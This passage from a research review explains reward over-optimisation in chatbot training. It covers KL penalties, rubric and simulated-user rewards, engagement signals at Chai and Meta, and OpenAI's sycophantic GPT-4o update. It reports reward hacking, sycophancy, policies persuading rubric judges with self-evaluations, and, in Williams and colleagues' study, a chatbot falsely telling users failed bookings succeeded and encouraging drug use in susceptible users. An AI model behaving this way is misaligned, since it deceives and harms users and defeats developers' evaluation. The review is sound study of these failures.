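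Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the reward model has learned to favour length, for example, the policy may write answers far longer than any in that data, when the extra length no longer helps. OpenAI's researchers had seen this happen in other experiments. The invented chatbot that asked about favourite food in every reply had the same problem.

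*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a more general explanation, based on trade-offs between qualities. Suppose a reward measures warmth but not accuracy. At first, a chatbot can become much warmer while losing little accuracy. Further increases in warmth add less and less that people value, or reduce accuracy more and more, until the loss outweighs the gain.

### The KL penalty and fresh comparisons

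The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would have done. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, and they used proximal policy optimisation, which already limits the size of each update. The penalty had clearly helped Jaques and colleagues, who used Q-learning and got near-nonsense without it.

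Collecting new comparisons is more promising, because it teaches the reward model about the replies the policy now writes. If training to a distance $d$ takes place in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \ln k.$$

In the example above, four stages would raise the true score from 1.79 to about 4.28 at a distance of 4.48. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

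Experiments with people suggest the same. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, and crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbots significantly higher. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons improved their summaries, with judges preferring the updated version for about 65% of texts, but made no difference to the cheerful stories.

### A target for each reward

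When developers combine several rewards, each may stop helping at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024) by training GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations. They used two rewards to score each line against the one a person had written. One, METEOR, measured similarity in wording, including synonyms. The other gave a point if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as informing or asking a question.

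The researchers first trained on each reward alone and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases the score rose and then fell, and they called the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. When they considered the two rewards together, the best combination of values differed from the two individual proxy points, because the rewards are correlated. Stopping training early can't solve over-optimisation for both rewards if one reaches its proxy point before the other.

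Their solution was to give each reward a target instead of a fixed weight. The policy stays as close as possible to the original model $p$ while its average rewards $v_i$ meet the targets $\theta_i$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu}\; -D_{KL}(\pi \parallel p) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

During training, each weight $\mu_i$ rises while its reward is below target and falls while the reward is above target. In one version, the weights can't go below zero, so training stops pushing a reward up once it meets its target. In another, they can become negative, so training pushes down a reward that has exceeded its target.

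Suppose a developer wants 65% of replies to contain a question, close to the rate that users enjoyed most in See and colleagues' study. If the chatbot asks a question in 50% of its replies, the gap is 0.15. With a step size of 2, a weight of 0.2 rises to 0.5. If the chatbot later asks a question in 90% of its replies, the gap is −0.25, and a weight of 0.2 falls to −0.3, so the chatbot loses reward for asking more questions.

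Both versions scored higher in evaluation than training with fixed weights, even though the researchers tuned those weights with as many runs as they used to find the targets. The version that allowed negative weights did slightly better, and was more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering its targets by 10% made the results worse.

This is good evidence that the method can hold rewards at chosen values, but it doesn't show that people would enjoy the conversations more, because no one rated the replies. The evaluation score averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety, which the researchers had chosen because over-optimisation showed up in them. Finding the targets for a real chatbot would require repeated human ratings during training. Setting a target also can't fix a crude measure, since a chatbot could ask questions at the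 right rate but keep repeating the same one.

### When people choose agreement over accuracy

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment couldn't measure another gap, the one between what people choose and what they want. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is an example of this gap. It became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

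In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used best-of-n sampling to test the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies more often repeated the user's mistakes and gave feedback that matched the user's opinion. Sampling with a reward model designed to avoid sycophancy consistently produced less sycophantic replies, so developers can reduce the problem without changing the policy.

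The researchers also compared replies that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written replies that endorsed it. Both people and reward models rated the endorsement higher in a non-negligible share of cases. When people favour the endorsement, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score it above the correction.

Later work suggests that this preference is weaker and less uniform than it might seem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies people chose were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between collections. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

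A slight average preference in the data can have a large effect on the chatbot, because training can amplify it. Suppose people choose an agreeable reply over a correct one 52.5% of the time. An accurate reward model would score the agreeable reply about 0.1 higher. If the original model agreed wrongly 20% of the time and the KL penalty had a strength of 0.05, the odds of agreeing wrongly would rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. The policy that maximises the penalised reward would then agree wrongly 65% of the time.

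### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the share of available points that a reply earns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used one set of written principles for all prompts. Newer rubrics often have criteria specific to each prompt. For the user who had a bad day, a rubric might require the chatbot to acknowledge that, ask what happened and avoid promising that tomorrow will be better.

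The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that policies often exploit rewards because a single number compresses too many goals. Scoring separate criteria makes this harder, since a reply can't earn every point through length or cheerfulness alone. It also lets a developer see which criterion a suspicious reply satisfied.

Policies still exploit loopholes in the criteria and in the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work in which some policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to persuade the judge that they had met the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which policies met the literal criteria of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell.

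*MetaRubric* (2026) tested the judge by deleting the part of a reply that had earned a point, and found that the judge sometimes still awarded the point. Such errors can make training reinforce a reply that it should discourage. Suppose four replies to a prompt earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is above the mean of 0.5, so training makes it more probable. If 0.2 of its reward was for content it did not contain, its correct reward is 0.4 and the correct mean is 0.45, so training should have made it less probable.

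Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, while *MetaRubric* ties points to supporting content and adapts the rubric as the policy changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the policy doesn't train against a fixed list. The paper also found that, on material unlike the training data, rubric scores produced the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured. Rubrics therefore appear to reduce some kinds of exploitation without removing the peak.

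Much of this work concerns medicine, science and following instructions, where it is easier to list what a good answer must contain. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), for example, had the policy grade its own answers and improved its performance on hard tasks, but tested it only on medical questions. It is harder to list what makes a good reply in casual conversation. A chatbot could earn full marks every time a user mentioned a bad day by acknowledging it, asking what happened and avoiding false promises, but a regular user might grow tired of the same three-part reply.

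## Simulated users that report how they feel, from 2025

Since 2025, some researchers have returned to rewarding the user's reaction instead of listing what a good reply must contain. A large language model plays the user and outputs a number for the user's mood. In one experiment, training with this reward raised a small chatbot's score for emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the best commercial models of the time. But the same simulator produced both the reward and the test score, and the evidence that its mood scores match the moods of real people is weak.

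### One training conversation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to comfort and advise people. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, where Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had built the simulator as a way of testing chatbots. A training conversation runs as follows:

1. The program picks one of 500 scenarios. Each contains a persona, a troubling event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the simulated user must not reveal.
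2. The simulated user opens the conversation and the chatbot replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3, the language model playing the user, writes down what the reply was trying to do, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character feels about it. It then gives a change in mood between −10 and +10.
4. The program adds the change to a mood score that runs from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message to suit the new mood.
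5. The conversation ends when the mood reaches 100, falls to 0 or hits the limit on turns. The final mood divided by 100 is the reward.

There are eight hidden intentions. Some characters, for instance, want to hear they were not at fault, while others want help reflecting on what they did. In the following example, a character's boss has taken credit for their work. The replies and mood changes are invented, and both characters start with a mood of 50.

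| Chatbot's reply | Wants to hear they were not at fault | Wants to learn from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| "You did nothing wrong. Your boss behaved badly." | +8 | −3 |
| "How could you make your part clearer next time?" | −5 | +7 |
| "It hurts when someone else gets the praise." | +4 | +2 |
| Final mood | 57 | 56 |
| Reward | 0.57 | 0.56 |

To earn more, the chatbot has to work out from the conversation which character it is talking to.

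### What a simulator adds to a sentiment classifier

The simulator tracks a character's mood separately from the character's messages, so the mood can fall by 5 while the character writes "Thanks, I'll think about it". A sentiment classifier would score only the words of the user's next message, which may just be polite. The simulator also uses the whole conversation and the character's purpose, whereas HappyBot's predictor of the user's next sentiment used only two turns. Unlike a record of past chats, the simulator can respond to any reply the chatbot generates.

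Wang and colleagues call the mood score "verifiable" and argue that it is less opaque than a learned reward model because written reasoning accompanies every change. A developer can read that reasoning and may notice a chatbot exploiting the score. But nothing outside the simulator checks whether the reasoning is right, whereas a program can check the answer to a sum. DeepSeek-V3 is itself a learned model, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes, as it can with a rubric judge.

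### Large gains on the simulator's own test

The researchers trained four versions of the chatbot, two with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and two with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task with their average. One version in each pair had to write out its thoughts before every reply and got no reward if it didn't. They tested all four on 100 new support scenarios and a separate set of everyday chats, again with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user.

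| Chatbot | Support score | Mood reached 100 | Mood ended below 10 | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written thoughts | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written thoughts | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written thoughts | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

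The best version almost matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, on emotional support, but stayed more than 20 points behind it in everyday chat. Training had little effect on its other abilities. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions, but rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on coding.

The versions without written thoughts tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you", and the one trained with PPO also lost much of its progress during training. Wang and colleagues found that the length of the chatbots' replies didn't explain the gains in the simulated users' reported moods. Praise and expressions of deeper empathy did become much more common.

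In 123 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user's hidden intention is to be told they were not at fault or to be praised for what they did. A chatbot that flatters these users earns a high reward whether or not they behaved well, so even a perfectly realistic simulator could teach sycophancy. Another 132 scenarios counteract this to some extent, because in them the user wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection.

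### Which remark deserves the credit

The final mood is a single number for the whole conversation. In the invented example, the first character ends with a mood of 57, so training would treat all three replies alike, including the one that lowered the mood by 5. This is the credit assignment problem again, but for whole replies instead of words.

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) gives each utterance its own reward in social tasks where a language model pursues a goal with another party. The reward is a weighted sum of scores on several dimensions, including progress towards the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. For example, a negotiator's threat might score 0.8 for the goal and −0.6 for the relationship, while a question about the other side's needs scores 0.4 and 0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the threat gets a reward of 0.38 and the question 0.43, whereas scoring only the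 goal would favour the threat.

*Sotopia-RL* reports that scoring utterances individually and scoring them on several dimensions were both critical for stable and effective training. It also acknowledges that social interaction is more ambiguous than mathematics or programming, where similar methods reward individual steps. How much one remark contributes is a matter of judgement, and the developer must again choose how to weight the dimensions.

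### Longer and more personal survey answers

Some recent systems use simulated users but reward something other than their mood. In Tang and Shang's *AURA* (2025), a chatbot conducts a survey about life at a university and tries to draw out fuller answers. It scores each answer by

$$Q = 0.20L + 0.20D + 0.35E + 0.25S.$$

The length score $L$ reaches its maximum of 1 at 29 words, and the self-disclosure score $D$ reaches 1 at three first-person pronouns. Emotion $E$ is the strength of the sentiment, whether positive or negative. Specificity $S$ is the fraction of three kinds of detail (who or what, when, and where) that the answer contains.

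For example, the invented answer "I felt awful when my lab partner ignored me at Ellis Library last Tuesday" has 14 words, three first-person pronouns and all three kinds of detail. If its emotion score is 0.6, its total is about 0.76, while "It's fine" would get less than 0.1. The reward is the change from one answer to the next, so going from "It's fine" to the longer answer would give a reward of nearly 0.7. The reward could be just as large if the user's answer expressed fury at the chatbot.

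The chatbot chooses among five types of question, such as asking for a specific example, asking for more detail or acknowledging the answer. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise uses the type with the highest expected reward. It updates these reward estimates after each answer. Tang and Shang set the starting estimates from 96 real conversations, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the participants in the evaluation. There were 80 simulated conversations, 20 for each version of the system, with four kinds of student.

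Over 15 exchanges, answer quality rose by 0.070 with the adaptive chatbot and fell by 0.006 with one that chose question types at fixed rates. The p-value for this difference was 0.044, but Tang and Shang compared three adaptive versions with the baseline and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.017. Final answers also scored higher with the adaptive chatbot (0.582 against 0.465), but about a third of that gap was already present in the first answer, before the chatbot could have learned anything.

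Tang and Shang also argue that the chatbot discovered the value of acknowledging answers, because it did so nearly ten times as often as the baseline. Random choice explains most of this increase:

| Share of random choices | Acknowledgements expected from random choice alone | Acknowledgements observed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Falling from 40% to 5% | about 4.3% | 3.8% |

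Requests for specific examples fell from 58.5% to 22.2% of questions, which is too large a drop for random choice to explain. The starting values may explain more of it than learning within a conversation does. Testing a chatbot with the same starting values but no further learning would have helped to settle this.

### A price for annoying the customer

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, trained a customer-service chatbot to collect information that is useful to the company. If a customer asks about the price of iron ore, for instance, the chatbot might answer and then ask whether they have been following stock levels. A small model decides at each turn whether to ask, and a larger one writes the reply. The researchers trained the small model first on labelled examples and then by REINFORCE, with these rewards:

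| Decision | Circumstances | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user gives the information | +2.0 |
| Ask | The user refuses or shows annoyance | −1.0 |
| Ask | The question gets no useful response | −0.2 |
| Wait | The user has just refused | +1.5 |
| Wait | The last question got no useful response | +0.3 |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited on the previous turn | −2.0 |

GPT-4o played the customers. Each customer had instructions to refuse if, for example, the chatbot interrupted, asked about something private or had not yet earned their trust.

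These numbers make a refusal profitable. If the chatbot asks at once and succeeds, it earns 2.0. If it asks too early, gets a refusal, waits a turn and then succeeds, it earns −1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. Waiting patiently for two turns costs more than a refusal does. The trained chatbot didn't drag out its conversations, which became shorter, but it did become pushier when GPT-4o mini wrote the replies. The researchers tested it on two collections of financial questions:

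| Measure | First collection, before and after REINFORCE | Second collection, before and after REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained the information | 88.1%, 93.4% | 64.6%, 81.3% |
| Questions refused or ignored | 7.7%, 13.7% | 21.1%, 35.5% |
| "Overall user satisfaction", out of 5 | 4.61, 4.51 | 4.15, 3.83 |

When another model wrote the replies, success rose and the refusal rate barely changed, so the reward doesn't inevitably cause the pushiness.

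The satisfaction score is an average of how smoothly the questions fit into the conversation and how often users accepted them, not a rating given by users. When GPT-5.2 wrote the replies, the chatbot answered only 76% of customers' own questions, compared with 92% and nearly 100% for the two systems it was tested against. It still got the highest satisfaction score of the three because the formula does not count unanswered questions.

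### Whether the moods match real feelings

Zhang and colleagues offer the main evidence for the simulator's realism. They compared its mood scores with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as that between counsellor and client. The mood scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the inventory and 0.79 with measures of empathy in individual replies.

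However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the inventory itself, by reading the thoughts it had written for the simulated user and judging how well they agreed with 12 of the inventory's statements. The result shows that the simulator is consistent with itself, but the thoughts and the change in mood should agree even if neither resembles what a person would feel, because the simulator generates the thoughts first.

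Real people enter the comparison indirectly, through Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the replies of anonymous chatbots. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the differences between their ranking and Arena's, and conclude that social skill is separate from general helpfulness. But the correlation between the two measures, calculated from the scores they publish for 11 chatbots, is 0.63, so chatbots that people prefer tend to leave the simulated user in a better mood. With so few chatbots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.9. Arena's voters also judge all kinds of tasks, and stronger models may do better on both measures.

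Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which six people played the customers and decided whether to answer. The trained chatbot again beat the two alternatives. This supports using simulated customers to rank chatbots, but the sample was small, the people were playing a part, and the test didn't compare their feelings with a simulator's. The researchers also noticed that simulated customers sometimes gave formulaic, evasive answers, such as saying they did not want to answer right now.

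Wang and colleagues' own experiments provide the strongest evidence against relying on the simulated users' moods. The researchers made a second simulator that revealed less about itself and responded well only when a reply met its hidden intention, whereas the original often responded well to general encouragement. Given the same sample of replies, the original's mood rose after 52.4% of them and the second simulator's after 33.1%. At most one of these figures can be right for a given group of people, and the researchers had no human reactions to compare them with.

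The choice of simulator affects both test scores and training. The best chatbot's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 when the stricter simulator played the user in the test. A chatbot trained with the stricter simulator scored lower on both tests, with 44.7 on the harder one and 66.4 on the original. Another trained the same way but without written thoughts scored 19.8 on the original test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak chatbot too little encouragement to learn from. If so, the most realistic simulator may not be the best one for training.

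Researchers could test directly whether the simulator's reported moods match people's by having people talk to a chatbot and report their mood after each reply, then giving the simulator the same conversations. The test should include chatbots trained against the simulator, since they may have learned to improve its reported mood without improving people's.

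## Live user reactions as the reward, from 2023

A company whose chatbot has millions of users can train a reward model on their real reactions instead of simulated ones. It can record whether people write back, ask for a different reply, tap a heart or return the next day. It can then run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the chatbot and compares how the groups behave. Companies have used this approach to increase the reactions they wanted, sometimes by a large margin. But it also led to a chatbot that kept saying goodbye, and it contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

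### Labels from ordinary use

Jaques and colleagues had about 46,000 recorded exchanges and very few votes. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They turned users' behaviour into labels of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) for each reply:

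- The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after the reply.
- The retry label is 1 if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.
- The star label is 1 if the user's rating, from one to four stars, reached a chosen level. The app asks for ratings on 5% of replies.

Suppose a user asks for a new version of the second reply and leaves after the fifth. With $K$ set to 2, the labels are:

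| Label | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No retry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These labels are free to collect but noisy. The fifth reply gets a continuation label of 0 whether the user left out of boredom or to catch a bus. A friendly goodbye usually gets 0 too, because the conversation is over, so a reward model trained on this label is likely to give farewells a low score.

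The reward model was a version of GPT-2, usually with 124 million parameters. For each message, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, so the chatbot was not trained on the reward. Choosing among four candidates gives a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.64 by Gao and colleagues' formula, so there is little room to exploit the reward.

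Choosing among 16 candidates instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer but quadrupled the computation needed to generate replies. Irvine and colleagues found that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3.0%. Conversation length therefore depends on the app's speed as well as on what the chatbot writes.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues tested whether users came back by giving separate groups of new users different versions of the chatbot for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users active on day 30.

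| Label used for the reward | Conversation length | Retries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The retry label hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, but the combined label's lead over the retry label is less certain. Conversation length was a poor guide to what users wanted, as it had been for Saleh and colleagues, whose longest chats were with their lowest-rated chatbot.

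It isn't clear why the retry label did better. A retry is a more direct sign of dissatisfaction than the end of a conversation, but all three rewards reduced retries by about the same amount. The size of the benefit is also hard to judge, because the published changes are relative. If 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

Star ratings were less useful because 84.3% were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. This suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones. The main results don't compare star ratings between the versions, so they don't show whether users who stayed longer also thought the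 conversations were better.

### Predicting hearts

Meta trained a chatbot using predicted user reactions as a reward. Users of Meta AI, its general assistant, can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), using a million replies, of which 100,000 had received a heart.

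They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The odds of returning were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that got a heart. This correlation may arise because people who enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause users to return, the largest increase in the experiment, from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, would raise those odds by about 0.02%.

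The researchers first tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had produced in A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test had the same limitation as Ghandeharioun and colleagues' test on twelve ordinary chatbots.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with a KL penalty. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version received at least a million user prompts.

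| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase with the higher weight is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase with the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent. One enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

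### A warm goodbye

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but it also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version trained with the higher weight sometimes answered meaningless messages with one goodbye after another. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

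In one published example, similar to the bad day discussed earlier, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline chatbot offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. The version trained for hearts left out the question, added that tough times are temporary and listed support resources. The reward model gave the second reply a higher score. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, asking follow-up questions made people more likeable.

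Chai's continuation label would have done the opposite and discouraged goodbyes, even when the user wanted to leave. Neither label measures whether the conversation should have ended.

Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. By the formula for pairwise choices, a gap of 0.07 means people would choose the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

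The reward model still worked as a predictor, since hearts rose along with its score. In the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, by contrast, the proxy and true scores diverged. The problem here was that hearts were an imperfect sign of a good reply, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would favour a warm goodbye.

The model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That might stop needless goodbyes, but only if the helpfulness model detects them.

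### Another team's decision not to train on reactions

A different team at Meta decided that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, but their main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging.

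After each release, the team selected new conversations, had annotators compare replies and trained new reward models. They then trained the next version by imitation and reinforcement learning and ran a seven-day A/B test. The team also trained models to predict whether users would write back within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumbs-up, and so on. In the end they used only two, for writing back and for thumbs-up, to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate. They found four problems with using such models as rewards:

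- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different share of positive reactions from others, so the model could predict a reaction without judging the reply.
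- The model relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

The first two problems directly favour the wrong reply. The last two matter less when training compares several replies to the same message, because those replies share the earlier conversation. But a model that relies on the earlier conversation may have learned little about what distinguishes one reply from another.

The team measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods during the test in which a user engaged with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous one, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

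Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose a group has 50 users who send 2 messages each and 50 who send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away 20 of the lighter users, the average rises 20% to 13.25, although nobody is sending more messages. Measuring breadth as well would reveal the loss of users. Some of the growth came from new features rather than the chatbot's conversation. Letting users ask for pictures, for example, increased breadth by 1.7%.

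### The twelfth version

The one failure was the twelfth version, for which the reward model had predicted an unusually large improvement. On messages from ordinary users, the model scored the twelfth version's reply higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On messages from internal testers, a reward model scored the twelfth version's reply higher only 43.7% of the time. When the company released the twelfth version, breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

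Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the kind of conversation they had trained the reward model on. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions did better, but the limit is a rule of thumb based on one failure. It could also miss problems that the reward model shares with the chatbot's users.

The twelfth version had also used far more emojis. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier turns. The researchers therefore had to clean up the training conversations as well as correct the reward model.

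People's direct judgements improved less than engagement did. Before the launch, annotators preferred each new version's replies to the previous version's in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh, so GPT-4o was still ahead. After the launch, the team relied mainly on engagement and automatic measures, so it is unclear whether later users would have rated the conversations more highly.

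### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows that offline tests and an A/B test can both miss a problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

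The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, newer data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.12. The honest reply still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, so training favours it even though each change had passed its own test.

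The new version did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it required before release covered it. Despite the testers' concerns, the company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

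By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A shorter account published a few days before the detailed one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. It promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and more control to users. The later account promises changes to how the company approves releases:

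- Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a release, even if A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to users who have volunteered to try them.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the reward weights or the A/B test. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. To find out how much the thumbs reward contributed, the company would have to train the same update without it and compare the two. There is much stronger evidence that the A/B test did not reveal the problem, because OpenAI had the results before it released the update.

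### Learning which users to flatter

An A/B test might miss harm more easily still if it affected only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model whose developers had already trained it to be safe, and repeated the following steps:

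1. The model talked to simulated users about personal problems, failed bookings, risky decisions or politics.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies.
3. The program marked conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-down.
4. The model trained on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from single good or bad examples instead of pairs.

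Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. It sometimes told users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they gave lower ratings when it admitted an error.

In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then divided users into two types. Most users had background descriptions that suggested they were independent, and they rated sound advice more highly. The rest seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were the second type, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

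A small group of susceptible users is enough because, under a KL penalty, the best policy's choice in each conversation depends on the rewards in that conversation, not on how common such users are. Suppose the original model encourages a susceptible user's drug use 1% of the time, and that encouragement earns a reward of 1 and sound advice earns 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy encourages this user more than 99% of the time. If the rewards are reversed for other users, it almost never encourages them. Making susceptible users rarer leaves fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change the best policy.

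If the chatbot couldn't tell the two types of user apart, encouragement would get an average reward of 0.02 and sound advice 0.98, so training would favour sound advice for everyone. The harm therefore depends on the chatbot having some evidence of which type it is talking to.

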